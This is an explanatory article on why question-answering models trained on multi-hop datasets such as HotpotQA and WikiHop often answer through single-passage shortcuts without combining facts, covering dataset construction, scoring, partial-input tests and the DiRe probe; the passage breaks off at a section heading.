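# Why question-answering models trained on multi-hop datasets often fail to learn to combine facts

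## Multi-hop questions, their datasets and the models trained on them

In multi-hop question answering, a model receives a question and some passages, and answering is meant to require combining facts from two or more of them. Researchers began publishing large datasets of such questions in 2017, expecting that a model trained on enough of them would learn to combine facts. From 2019 onward, diagnostic studies showed that models could score well without doing so, and that a model limited to one passage at a time did about as well as most models designed to combine facts. This is partly because of how people built the datasets and partly because of what models are scored on during training.

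### One hop and two

Multi-hop question answering grew out of reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question about a given passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a standard reading comprehension dataset, *SQuAD*, by having crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a *span*, a stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", from the phrase "under gravity" in the paragraph. The team labelled 192 of the questions by hand and found that only 13.6% needed more than one sentence, including those that needed another sentence only to work out what a pronoun referred to.

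A single-hop question has the form r(e), where e is an entity and r is a relation to look up. In "What was the bonobo formerly called?", e is the bonobo and r is "former name". A two-hop question replaces the entity with a description that must itself be looked up, so its form is r2(r1(e1)). The question includes e1 and both relations but not r1(e1), the *bridge entity*, which links the first fact to the second.

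Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, print a good specimen from HotpotQA, a dataset of some 113,000 questions. It asks for the former name of an animal, namely the one whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. Here e1 is the reserve, r1 is "the animal it protects" and r2 is "former name". The intended solution has two steps:

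1. A paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, gives the purpose of the reserve as protecting the habitat of bonobo apes. So r1(e1) is the bonobo.
2. A separate paragraph, on the bonobo, gives its earlier name, the pygmy chimpanzee. So r2(bonobo) is "pygmy chimpanzee", the final answer.

These two paragraphs, which hold the facts the question calls for, are the *gold paragraphs*. Each settles one *sub-question*: which animal does the reserve protect, and what was that animal formerly called? The bonobo is the *intermediate answer*, and on the intended route nobody can fill in the second sub-question without it. (The chain also hides a small extra inference, since the question uses the French name of the reserve and the paragraph an English one.)

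In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) call the term *hop* ambiguous, because in some datasets a hop leads from one document to another and in others from one section of a long document to the next. They define a question as multi-hop, given a set of contexts (sentences, paragraphs or whole documents), if some subset of more than one context entails the answer. A reasoning chain is that subset ordered so that each context leads to the next and the last leads to the answer, and each step in the chain is a hop.

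Mavi and colleagues require more than one context to rule out questions that a single hop can solve, but their formula does not quite do this. If one paragraph entails the answer, then that paragraph plus any other also entails it, and the pair passes the test. In their prose, they set a stronger condition, that each intermediate conclusion be a *necessary* premise for the next. The stronger condition matters here, and a dataset can satisfy the formula without meeting that condition.

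### How HotpotQA was made

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that people had written freely, without being limited to the relations in a database. In pilot studies they gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets the workers could find nothing meaningful to ask. The team then turned to the links between Wikipedia articles. If the first paragraph of article a linked to article b, they treated the pair as a candidate, with b as the likely bridge. In the question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. They restricted b to a hand-curated set of pages, because an article on a country, say, is linked from many pages and often has little in common with them. A worker then saw the first paragraphs of both articles and wrote a question that required both.

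Bridge pairs made up three quarters of the sampling. For the other quarter, workers saw two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things and wrote a *comparison question*, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" These questions have no bridge entity, and answering one means looking up the same property for two named entities and comparing the results. The team was already watching for questions that could be answered from one paragraph, so it added yes/no comparisons. The Iron Maiden paragraph is enough to tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC comes from the UK, but telling whether the two bands come from the same country takes both paragraphs.

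Workers also marked the sentences that determined the answer. These annotated sentences are the *supporting facts*, and they come with the dataset, so that a model can learn from them and researchers can check whether it picks them out. From a sample of 100 development and test questions, Yang and colleagues estimated what kind of reasoning the dataset calls for:

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
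|---|---|---|
| Find the bridge entity, then look up a fact about it | 42% | "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" |
| Compare two entities | 27% | "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" |
| Find the entity that has several properties at once | 15% | "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra"?" |
| Infer a property of a named entity through a bridge | 6% | "What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in?" |
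| Use more than two supporting facts | 2% | Which other towns joined the ward that gave a camera chain its name? |
| One paragraph only | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

The estimate that only 6% of the questions are single-hop is based on each question and its two gold paragraphs, but a model in the standard version of HotpotQA gets ten paragraphs in shuffled order. The other eight are *distractors*, paragraphs that do not help to answer the question. (In the harder "full wiki" version, the model has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.) The team chose the distractors automatically, using the finished question as a search query. The search ranked paragraphs by bigram tf-idf, a similarity score that counts shared words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. For the bonobo question, it returned eight paragraphs that all contain the phrase "Réserve naturelle",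 including ones about a protected area in northern France, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and several islands in the Caribbean.

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) points out that the workers never saw the distractors, so nothing guarantees that both gold paragraphs are necessary once the other eight are added. A worker could write a question that depended on both paragraphs of a pair, but whether a model needs both also depends on the eight distractors, which a word-matching formula picked afterwards.

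The training questions are easier than the test questions by design. Yang and colleagues sampled questions from their most productive contributors. If a contributor's sampled questions overwhelmingly needed only one paragraph, they moved everything that person had written into a part called *train-easy*, which has 18,089 questions. They then trained a model on portions of the remaining questions and tested it on the rest. The 56,814 questions that it answered correctly and with high confidence became *train-medium*. The development set and the two test sets, of 7,405 questions each, came from what was left. The team kept both easier parts in the training set because their model did best with them. About a fifth of the training questions therefore come from a part that the team itself judged to be mostly single-hop.

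### WikiHop

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop a year before HotpotQA appeared, and generated its questions automatically from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity. Removing the last entity turns a fact into a query, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). The model receives the query, several documents and a list of candidate answers, here including Iran, India, Pakistan and Somalia. The article on the gardens places them in Mumbai, overlooking the Arabian Sea, but doesn't name the country. The article on Mumbai identifies it as a city in India. An article on the Arabian Sea mentions all four countries, which makes the wrong candidates plausible.

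The procedure for building WikiHop first discarded every fact whose answer already appeared in the article about the starting entity. It then followed links from that article through chains of up to three documents. Each entity of the right type that it reached became a candidate answer, and the documents along the way became the text. A training question has about 20 candidates and 14 documents on average. This design is sounder than HotpotQA's in one respect, because the irrelevant documents lead to rival answers of the same type as the true one, which HotpotQA's use of tf-idf does not ensure.

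In the automatically built dataset, some documents made the answer easy to guess regardless of the query. If the article on London was present, for example, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom. Welbl and colleagues found that a rule based only on such co-occurrences would have reached 74.6% accuracy. Removing the examples responsible lowered the rule's accuracy to 36.7% and shrank the training set from about 528,000 questions to about 44,000. Crowd workers also checked part of the development set. Among the facts they judged at least likely to be supported by the documents, a majority vote marked 44.1% as needing only one document. In many of these cases the document contained a hint, such as "Polish footballer" for a query about citizenship. To get a cleaner measure, the team validated part of the test set by hand, keeping only questions whose answer followed from the text and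 required several documents.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, treat the form of the answer as the main difference between WikiHop and HotpotQA. A WikiHop model picks its answer from a list, while a HotpotQA model has to choose among all the spans in ten paragraphs. Later datasets, such as 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, were built in other ways. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes their questions as requiring two to four hops.

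### How a reader learns from them

A model that takes in a question and text and returns an answer is called a *reader*. Most readers for HotpotQA are *end-to-end*: a single network goes from input to final answer, with no separate module for each step. In the baseline of Yang and colleagues, the network turns each word of the question and the ten paragraphs into a vector, a list of numbers. It compares every question word with every paragraph word, then the paragraph words with one another, updating the vectors each time. It then gives each position in the text a probability that the answer starts there and a probability that it ends there. The prediction is the span from i to j for which p_start(i) × p_end(j) is largest. A small classifier predicts beforehand whether the answer should be a span, a "yes" or a "no".

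Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the prediction is from the reference answer. In its usual form, for an answer that runs from position s to position t, the loss is

−log p_start(s) − log p_end(t).

For the bonobo question, the loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the words "pygmy chimpanzee" in the bonobo paragraph. Neither term of the loss refers to the reserve, or to the bonobo as the link between the paragraphs. The network learns to find the intermediate answer only if doing so helps it predict the final one.

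HotpotQA also allows a stronger training signal. A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact, and a second term in the loss penalizes wrong estimates. Training then rewards the network for marking both the sentence on the reserve and the one on the pygmy chimpanzee. But the classifier labels sentences one at a time, and the added loss doesn't measure whether the network used one sentence to reach the other. In the baseline, the supporting-fact loss raised the answer F1 modestly, from 56.19 to 58.28.

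### Exact match and F1

That score, F1, and the stricter exact match (EM) come from SQuAD. For each question, EM is 1 if the predicted string equals the reference and 0 otherwise, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first lowercases both strings and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then computes precision P, the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, and recall R, the share of reference words that occur in the prediction. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). For "yes" and "no" answers, F1 is either 0 or 1. Researchers average each score over the test set and usually report it out of 100.

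An example from Jiang and Bansal shows the difference. A HotpotQA question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, an organisation that compiles football statistics. The reference answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". If a model answers "World's Best Defender", EM is 0. But two of the three words in each answer match, so P, R and F1 are all 2/3 (0.67), even though the answer is wrong. By the same calculation, "dwarf chimpanzee" would score an F1 of 0.5 on the bonobo question, although the gold paragraph lists it as another, less common name. F1 measures overlap in wording, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

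Yang and colleagues score the supporting facts in the same way. They also report a joint F1, calculated from the product of the two precisions and the product of the two recalls. Their baseline had an F1 of 58.28 on answers and 66.66 on supporting facts, but only 40.86 jointly. The joint score penalizes a model that gets the answer but misses the evidence, but it doesn't measure whether a model that found both connected them.

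These measures have since become training signals. Much of the 2026 work on HotpotQA uses reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are language models that issue search queries before answering. The agent completes an attempt and then receives a numerical reward. In *CO-GRAFT* (2026), the reward is EM on the final answer plus a small bonus for correct formatting. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses F1, with scores below 0.3 set to zero, and trains on all 90,447 HotpotQA training questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) has much the same rule, under which "World's Best Defender" would receive a reward of 0.67. *SEEDS* (2026) also rewards the agent for opening documents whose titles match the supporting facts, so the agent is rewarded for finding a bridge document even when it doesn't contain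 the answer.

### From the score to the reasoning

The 2018 baseline on HotpotQA scored 58 to 59 F1, while crowd workers scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. A fine-tuned system described in *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023) reached 85.04 F1 and 72.69 EM, with 90.09 F1 on supporting facts. *GRASP* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly regard the dataset as nearly solved.

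A high score on a multi-hop dataset does not by itself show that a model has learned to combine facts. That conclusion assumes the questions cannot be answered any other way. Ideally, according to Chen and Durrett, a model should not be able to do well on a multi-hop dataset without multi-hop reasoning, but the scoring does not check how a model reaches its answer. A model that returns "pygmy chimpanzee" gets an EM of 1 whether or not it established which animal the reserve protects.

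## Answering from a single passage

Researchers can test whether a dataset requires combining passages by building a model that cannot combine them and measuring its score. If every question needed facts from two paragraphs, the model would do little better than guessing. A high score means many questions have shortcuts.

A *partial-input test* withholds something from a model to see whether it still answers correctly. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran such tests on ordinary reading comprehension datasets, in some cases giving the model the passage without the question. The passage-only models were more than 50% accurate on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificially generated problems. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure, which is to remove the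 same part of the input from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the shortened examples, and test it on the shortened test set. For multi-hop questions, the model can keep the whole question and every paragraph, as long as it processes the paragraphs separately, so that nothing in one affects how it reads another.

### One paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a model of this kind from BERT, a neural network that learns from a large amount of general text before researchers train it on a particular task. Their *single-paragraph BERT* handles a HotpotQA question and its ten paragraphs as follows:

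1. It joins the question to one paragraph, with a separator between them, and runs BERT on the pair. This happens ten times, once for each paragraph.
2. From each pair it computes four scores. Three of them, y_span, y_yes and y_no, indicate whether the answer is a stretch of the paragraph, a "yes" or a "no". The fourth, y_empty, indicates that the paragraph doesn't contain the answer.
3. It also finds the best span in each paragraph, using the product of start and end probabilities as the HotpotQA baseline does.
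4. It compares the ten values of y_empty and keeps the paragraph with the lowest.
5. It returns that paragraph's span, "yes" or "no", depending on which of the other three scores is highest.

In training, the target for y_empty is 0 for a paragraph that contains the answer and 1 for the rest. The model processes each paragraph separately until step 4, where it compares ten numbers. The word "bonobo" in the paragraph on the Lomako reserve therefore cannot affect how the model processes the paragraph on the bonobo.

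Single-paragraph BERT scored 67.08 F1 on the HotpotQA development set. On the public leaderboard in March 2019, the best system scored 69.76 and several others scored between 66 and 69. The leaderboard used the hidden test set, so the comparison is not exact, but development and test scores on HotpotQA usually differ by only about a point. The 2018 baseline, which lets information pass between all ten paragraphs, scored only 58.28, but much of that nine-point difference must come from BERT's pretraining, which the baseline lacked. DFGN + BERT is a fairer comparison. It adds a graph network to BERT to pass information between paragraphs, and it scored 68.49, about a point and a half higher than single-paragraph BERT.

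A second experiment with the same model compares training on single-hop questions alone with training on all of HotpotQA. In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019), a version trained only on SQuAD and the *train-easy* part of HotpotQA scored 56.27, and training on all of HotpotQA raised the score to 67.08. The model cannot combine paragraphs, so none of the nearly 11-point gain can come from learning to do so. The score rose from 62.77 to 69.41 on bridge questions and from 30.40 to 57.81 on comparison questions.

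The same paper also used single-hop training to sort the development set. It trained three copies of the model on single-hop data and marked the 3,426 of 7,405 questions that all three could solve. Single-paragraph BERT, trained on all of HotpotQA, still scored 53.38 on the remaining 3,979, which should be the harder, multi-hop questions.

Later dataset builders used the same test to check their own datasets. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, reports that a single-hop BERT scored 55.9 F1 on it, 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA. In *MuSiQue* (2021), a similar one-paragraph model trained on 20,000 questions from each dataset scored 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue.

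### Matching the type of answer

The bonobo question shows the most common way a model can answer from one paragraph. The question asks for the former name of an animal, and the eight distractors are all about places. Two of them mention animals in passing, but only the paragraph on the bonobo is about an animal, and it contains the words "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". A model can therefore find the answer by looking for an animal with a former name, without using the paragraph on the reserve to work out which animal it protects.

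Before anyone applied this idea to HotpotQA, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested it in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* by giving a model only the first few words of each question. For example, one SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer. With only the first four words, the F1 of BiDAF, a standard question-answering model of the time, fell from 77.2 to 44.6 on SQuAD, and with only the first word it fell to 14.9.

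Min and colleagues ran a similar test on HotpotQA, keeping only five words of each question, starting from the question word. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the reserve nor any animal. A question about the career of an actress who played a certain film role becomes "What government position was held". On these shortened questions, the F1 of single-paragraph BERT fell from 67.08 to 52.13, so the model kept more than three quarters of its score. BiDAF kept under three fifths of its score on SQuAD with four words. The comparison is rough because the models and the cuts differ, but it suggests that the missing words matter less in HotpotQA than in SQuAD, where most questions are single-hop, even though they hold most of the multi-hop structure in HotpotQA.

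### Word overlap near the answer

Chen and Durrett restricted their model further, to a single sentence at a time, and gave it an easier task. It only had to pick the sentence that contains the answer. The simpler of their two versions turns the question and each sentence into vectors h_q and h_s and gives the sentence the score

h_sᵀ W h_q,

where W is a matrix that the model learns. The scores of all the sentences then become probabilities that add up to 1, and training raises the total probability of the sentences that contain the answer. This version picked a correct sentence for 45.4% of HotpotQA questions and 60.9% of WikiHop queries. A stronger version, in which the words of the question and the sentence interact before the model scores the sentence, reached 57.2% and 66.1%. Picking a sentence at random would succeed 5.4% and 6.5% of the time. On SQuAD, the stronger version reached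 88.0%.

One example shows how a model can answer correctly without combining two facts. The question asks in which city a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family has its head office. One sentence says that the family is known for its involvement in hotels through the Oberoi Group, the bridge entity. Another says that the Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. The second sentence shares the words "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, so a model that counts shared words will choose it without using the first sentence to link the family to the group.

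Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their test may overstate what a single-hop model can do on HotpotQA, because a sentence sometimes contains several plausible answers and choosing among them takes other context. They also compare the 57.2% with the result of a full span reader, which gave the exact answer for 42.45% of HotpotQA questions, and suggest that the full reader may be doing no more than strong single-sentence matching. That is possible, but the full reader could also have scored lower simply because extracting the right words from a sentence is harder than finding the right sentence.

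### Candidate lists

The list of candidate answers in WikiHop gives models shortcuts. Chen and Durrett trained a model on the query and the candidates, without the documents, and it picked the right candidate 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that did use the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. The highest of these scores, about five points above the model without documents, came from Entity-GCN, a graph network that links mentions of entities across documents.

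The list of candidate answers often narrows the choice by type. For a query about the employer of someone named Navarro, the National Autonomous University of Mexico is the only candidate that could employ anyone. Welbl and colleagues tried to prevent this by admitting only candidates of the right type, but evidently some lists still mixed types. Some answers are also more common than others. A rule that picks the candidate most often correct for the same relation in the training data scored 38.8% on the test set, against 11.5% for random choice.

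Sugawara and colleagues found the same weakness by removing part of the query. They gave BiDAF the WikiHop documents but only the relation from the query, such as "country of citizenship" without the person's name. Its exact match score fell only from 43.8 to 42.0.

Welbl and colleagues also released a masked version of WikiHop, in which a random placeholder such as "MASK7" replaces each candidate's name wherever it occurs. The placeholders change from one question to the next, so a model can't learn that some answers are more common than others. On this version the frequency rule scored 12.0%, which is no better than chance. BiDAF's score rose from 42.9% to 54.5%, perhaps because it had only 100 one-word placeholders to choose from instead of a large vocabulary of names. Chen and Durrett's no-text result applies to the unmasked version.

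Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice dataset to find out how much depends on the form of the answer. For each question, they combined the right answer with nine entities picked at random from the paragraphs. They then compared the no-text model with two models that read the paragraphs. One was a version of the HotpotQA baseline. The other was a memory network, which goes over the text several times and updates a stored vector after each pass to gather information in steps.

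| Model | Multiple-choice HotpotQA | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|
| No text, only question and candidates | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| Memory network | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| HotpotQA baseline, trained on multiple choice | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| HotpotQA baseline, trained to extract spans | 76.0% | 59.9% |

When Chen and Durrett trained models on a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, a model that read the paragraphs scored two points higher than one that saw no text. Adding more wrong options lowered every score, but the no-text model stayed close to the others. The wrong options were random entities, and they concede that a carefully built multiple-choice dataset might be harder.

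For the last row of the table, Chen and Durrett trained the baseline to find the answer among all the spans in the paragraphs and gave it the ten options only at test time. Its answer was the highest-scoring span that matched one of the options. This gave the best result on HotpotQA, presumably because a model that sees no options in training cannot learn to match questions with them. The method brought no such gain on WikiHop, where the documents don't mark which mention of the answer is the relevant one and training used the first. Chen and Durrett recommend span answers to prevent this matching, but they don't think span answers solve the whole problem, since their sentence-by-sentence models did well on HotpotQA in its original form.

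### Redundant conditions, and people with a paragraph missing

Min and colleagues also tested whether people could answer without one of the two gold paragraphs, both of which the question writers had intended to be necessary. They gave 200 bridge questions from the HotpotQA development set to graduate students in natural language processing. One group received all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another received nine, including the gold paragraph that contains the answer but not the other one, and scored 82.06, about five points lower.

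To see why, the team classified 100 bridge questions by hand, taking each question's distractors into account. They set aside four because the annotated answers were wrong or ambiguous.

| Category | Share | Example | Why one paragraph is or isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | The distractors mention several universities |
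| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | Kaiser Ventures had only one founder |
| Single-hop | 8% | When was Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" released? | One sentence gives the answer |

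Weak distractors can in principle be fixed, since a second actress with a government post would make the *Kiss and Tell* question multi-hop. But when Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with harder ones, a one-paragraph model trained on the new ones recovered most of its score. Changing the distractors cannot fix questions with redundant evidence. The first condition in the Kaiser Ventures question already identifies the founder, so describing him as an industrialist and the father of shipbuilding makes the question longer but no harder to answer.

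Together, the last two rows make up 34% of the sample, far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues judged answerable from one paragraph. The samples differ, since theirs included comparison questions, but most of the gap probably comes from how each team defined needing a paragraph. A reader needs both gold paragraphs to confirm that the founder of Kaiser Ventures meets every condition in the question, but only one to find his name, and the dataset scores only the name.

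The classification is in tension with the study of people, because if 27% of bridge questions need both paragraphs, taking one away should have lowered the students' scores by much more than five points. Some students may have known the missing fact or guessed well. Min and colleagues note that a model could also do well on the multi-hop questions by guessing among two or three answers of the right type, but they didn't test this. The 27% is best read as the share of questions for which one paragraph does not determine the answer, and a one-paragraph reader will fail on a smaller share. Both studies are small, and the categories rest on the team's own judgement.

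### Comparison questions

Comparison questions work as a control because their logic often requires both facts, whatever the distractors, so a one-paragraph model should fail on them. Min and colleagues used a program to find the two entities in each question and categorize it by which of ten operations it called for, such as "which is greater" or "are both true". The program's rules covered all but 2% of the questions.

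| Category | Share | Example | F1 of single-paragraph BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 45% | "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" | 54.46 |
| Depends on the facts | 36% | "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" | 56.16 |
| Single-hop | 17% | "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" | 70.54 |

The first question can't be answered from one birth date because it requires comparing two. One paragraph is enough for the second question only if it shows that its subject is not a magazine, which makes the answer "no". Either writer's paragraph is enough for the third, because if one writer is not from England, the answer must be the other. Yang and colleagues had noticed this flaw in their Iron Maiden example and tried to reduce it with yes/no questions.

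Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50. Single-paragraph BERT scored only a little above that on the first two categories. It did much better on the single-hop questions, as one would expect if its high overall score comes from shortcuts and not from combining paragraphs.

*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* tests single-paragraph BERT on reversed questions. In 665 comparison questions, words were automatically changed, such as "earlier" to "later", so that the other entity became the right answer. The model's F1 fell from 54.65 on the originals to 32.49 on the reversed versions. The lower of the two scores for each pair averaged 19.27, whereas guessing at random between the two entities would get both questions right about a quarter of the time.

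### What the method can and cannot show

A restricted model's low score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, so that the two words together revealed the correct label but neither did alone. A model given only one sentence could not use the code, but a model given both could get a perfect score without understanding either. They also found a natural example in the unaltered data. A model given only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate, and adding the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a person, raised this to 74.6%. Similarly, if single-paragraph BERT fails on a question, this rules out only that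 particular shortcut. The question may still have others, including some that use two paragraphs without connecting them.

A high score from the restricted model doesn't show how a model given the full input reaches its answers, because the two are trained separately. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that a partial-input test can reveal patterns in a dataset but is not suitable for studying a model that receives the full input. According to the same paper, giving the full model a shortened input is also inconclusive. If its answers change, it may have relied on the missing part, or the shortened inputs may simply have been unlike any it saw in training.

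Models trained on flawed data sometimes use the whole input. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples from SNLI and a related dataset that a restricted or very simple model had labelled correctly. They edited the context by hand so that the right label changed, and left the rest as it was. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer. Across the 600 edited examples, the full model gave the new label about 75% to 90% of the time in nearly every category. The exception was the change from "neutral" to "entailment", where it did so only 42% of the time, so the title somewhat overstates the results. These are inference models, and HotpotQA readers may not behave the same way, but the study shows that a flaw in a dataset is not enough to prove that a model trained on it has the same flaw.

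Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT on HotpotQA in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, leaving out comparison questions. BERT scored 77.86 F1 when trained and tested on only the paragraph containing the answer. Adding the other gold paragraph, which should have supplied half the evidence, before the answer paragraph raised the score by only 1.29 points, to 79.15. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were learning much less multi-hop reasoning than people had thought.

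The first paragraph did contain useful information, because a modified BERT that explicitly matched the answer paragraph against both the question and the first paragraph scored 80.77. But Wang and colleagues point out that most of the questions have shortcuts, so even a model that always connected the paragraphs would have had little room to improve. Two models with similar scores may also answer in different ways. The model given both paragraphs might follow the chain on many questions that the other solves by type matching.

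Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* that the single-paragraph results show models can cheat, but not how much existing models do. To estimate this, they test a model on the same question twice, removing a different needed fact each time.

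## Finding both facts without connecting them

A model can find every fact a question needs without combining them. Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One sentence in the text dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to 1947. The model is supposed to take the year from the first sentence and use it to choose the right sentence about independence. But only one sentence mentions the Cold War, and only one says when a country became independent, so a model can find each by its keywords and return "India" with both sentences as evidence, without comparing the years.

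This is *disconnected reasoning*: finding the needed facts separately, without using one to select or interpret another. A one-paragraph reader's design prevents it from combining the gold paragraphs. The model in the Cold War example receives the whole text and finds both facts, so it also gets full marks for supporting facts and on HotpotQA's joint score. Under Trivedi and colleagues' minimum standard for *connected reasoning*, information from at least one supporting fact must affect how the model selects or uses another. The model may find the first fact independently of the others, as long as it uses that fact to find the next.

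They test for a consequence of not combining facts, without trying to define proper synthesis, which depends on the question. If a model looks for the two sentences separately, deleting the one about the Cold War should not change how it uses the one about India.

### The DiRe condition

They call the test the *DiRe condition*, short for "disconnected reasoning". It applies to a question with a text C, which is a set of facts, and a set F of two or more supporting facts within C. For HotpotQA, they treated each paragraph as one fact. The test has four steps:

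1. Split F into two parts, A and B, so that each fact falls into exactly one part and neither part is empty.
2. Run the model on the question with B missing from the text, and again with A missing.
3. Combine the two outputs by a fixed rule that ignores how the facts relate to each other.
4. Compare the result with the correct output for the question.

If the result is correct for at least one way of splitting F, the model meets the condition and counts as reasoning disconnectedly on that question. The rule in step 3 depends on the task. For answers, the model gives each answer a confidence score s, and the rule keeps the more confident of the two:

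a = argmax s(a), for a in {a1, a2}.

For supporting facts, the rule takes the union of the two sets that the model returned, G1 ∪ G2, which should equal F. The model never receives parts A and B together, so neither part can affect how it handles the other.

Two supporting facts can be split into two non-empty parts in only one way. With n facts, each can go into either part, which gives 2^n assignments. Two of these leave a part empty, and swapping the two parts doesn't make a new split, so there are (2^n − 2)/2 = 2^(n−1) − 1 splits. Three facts have three splits, and four facts have seven.

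A question from *MuSiQue* shows why the test has to try every split. It asks which currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. One fact places his death in Belfast, a second places Belfast in Northern Ireland, and a third gives the currency there as the pound sterling. Suppose a model uses the Giles fact to find the Belfast fact, but finds the currency fact separately because the text mentions only one currency. Splitting off the currency fact reveals this, because the model can find the other two facts without it and can find it without them. If the test splits off the Giles fact instead, the model misses the Belfast fact, so the union is incomplete and the model appears to connect the facts. The score for a question is therefore the highest score over all splits. Longer chains have more splits, which give a model more chances to meet the condition by luck, so DiRe scores for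 two-step and four-step questions are not strictly comparable.

### One question worked by hand

The set of shortened questions that the test generates is the *DiRe probe*. For the Cold War question it contains two versions, each with one gold paragraph missing. Trivedi and colleagues also put a third relevant-looking fact in the text, about a war that started in 1950. Suppose a model gives these outputs (the confidences and the wrong answer are invented):

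| Missing paragraph | Answer | Confidence | Paragraphs returned as supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War | India | 0.8 | India; war of 1950 |
| India | Soviet Union | 0.3 | Cold War |

The combined answer is "India" because it has the higher confidence. This is correct, so the answer's EM and F1 are both 1. The union of the supporting paragraphs is India, the war of 1950 and the Cold War. Two of the three are correct and no correct paragraph is missing, so their precision is 2/3, recall is 1, F1 is 0.8 and EM is 0.

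The two scores can differ this much in practice too. In *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022), a BERT reader given the probe scored 73.9 F1 on supporting paragraphs but only 17.3 EM. HotpotQA always has two gold paragraphs, so a reader trained on it learns to return two. When one is missing, the second paragraph it returns must be wrong. If that happens in both versions, the union has two right paragraphs and two wrong ones, and F1 is 67. Much of the 73.9 could therefore come from always returning two paragraphs, which a model that connects facts would also learn to do.

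To measure how much of a model's normal score could come from disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues compare its normal score and its probe score on each question and keep the lower one. Four invented questions show why:

| Question | Full text | Probe | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 50 |

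The model gets question 3 right only when a paragraph is missing, perhaps because the full text contains a tempting wrong answer. That correct answer isn't part of its normal score, so it can't explain any of that score. Subtracting one average from the other would give 75 − 75 = 0, even though the model answered question 2 only with both facts present. Taking the lower of the two scores for each question gives a DiRe score of 50, and the remaining 25 points of the normal score count as coming from the combination of facts.

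This score describes one trained model. To assess a dataset, Trivedi and colleagues train a strong model on the probe and report its score, which shows how well a model could do on the dataset if it were trained to answer without connecting facts.

### How much of the score is left

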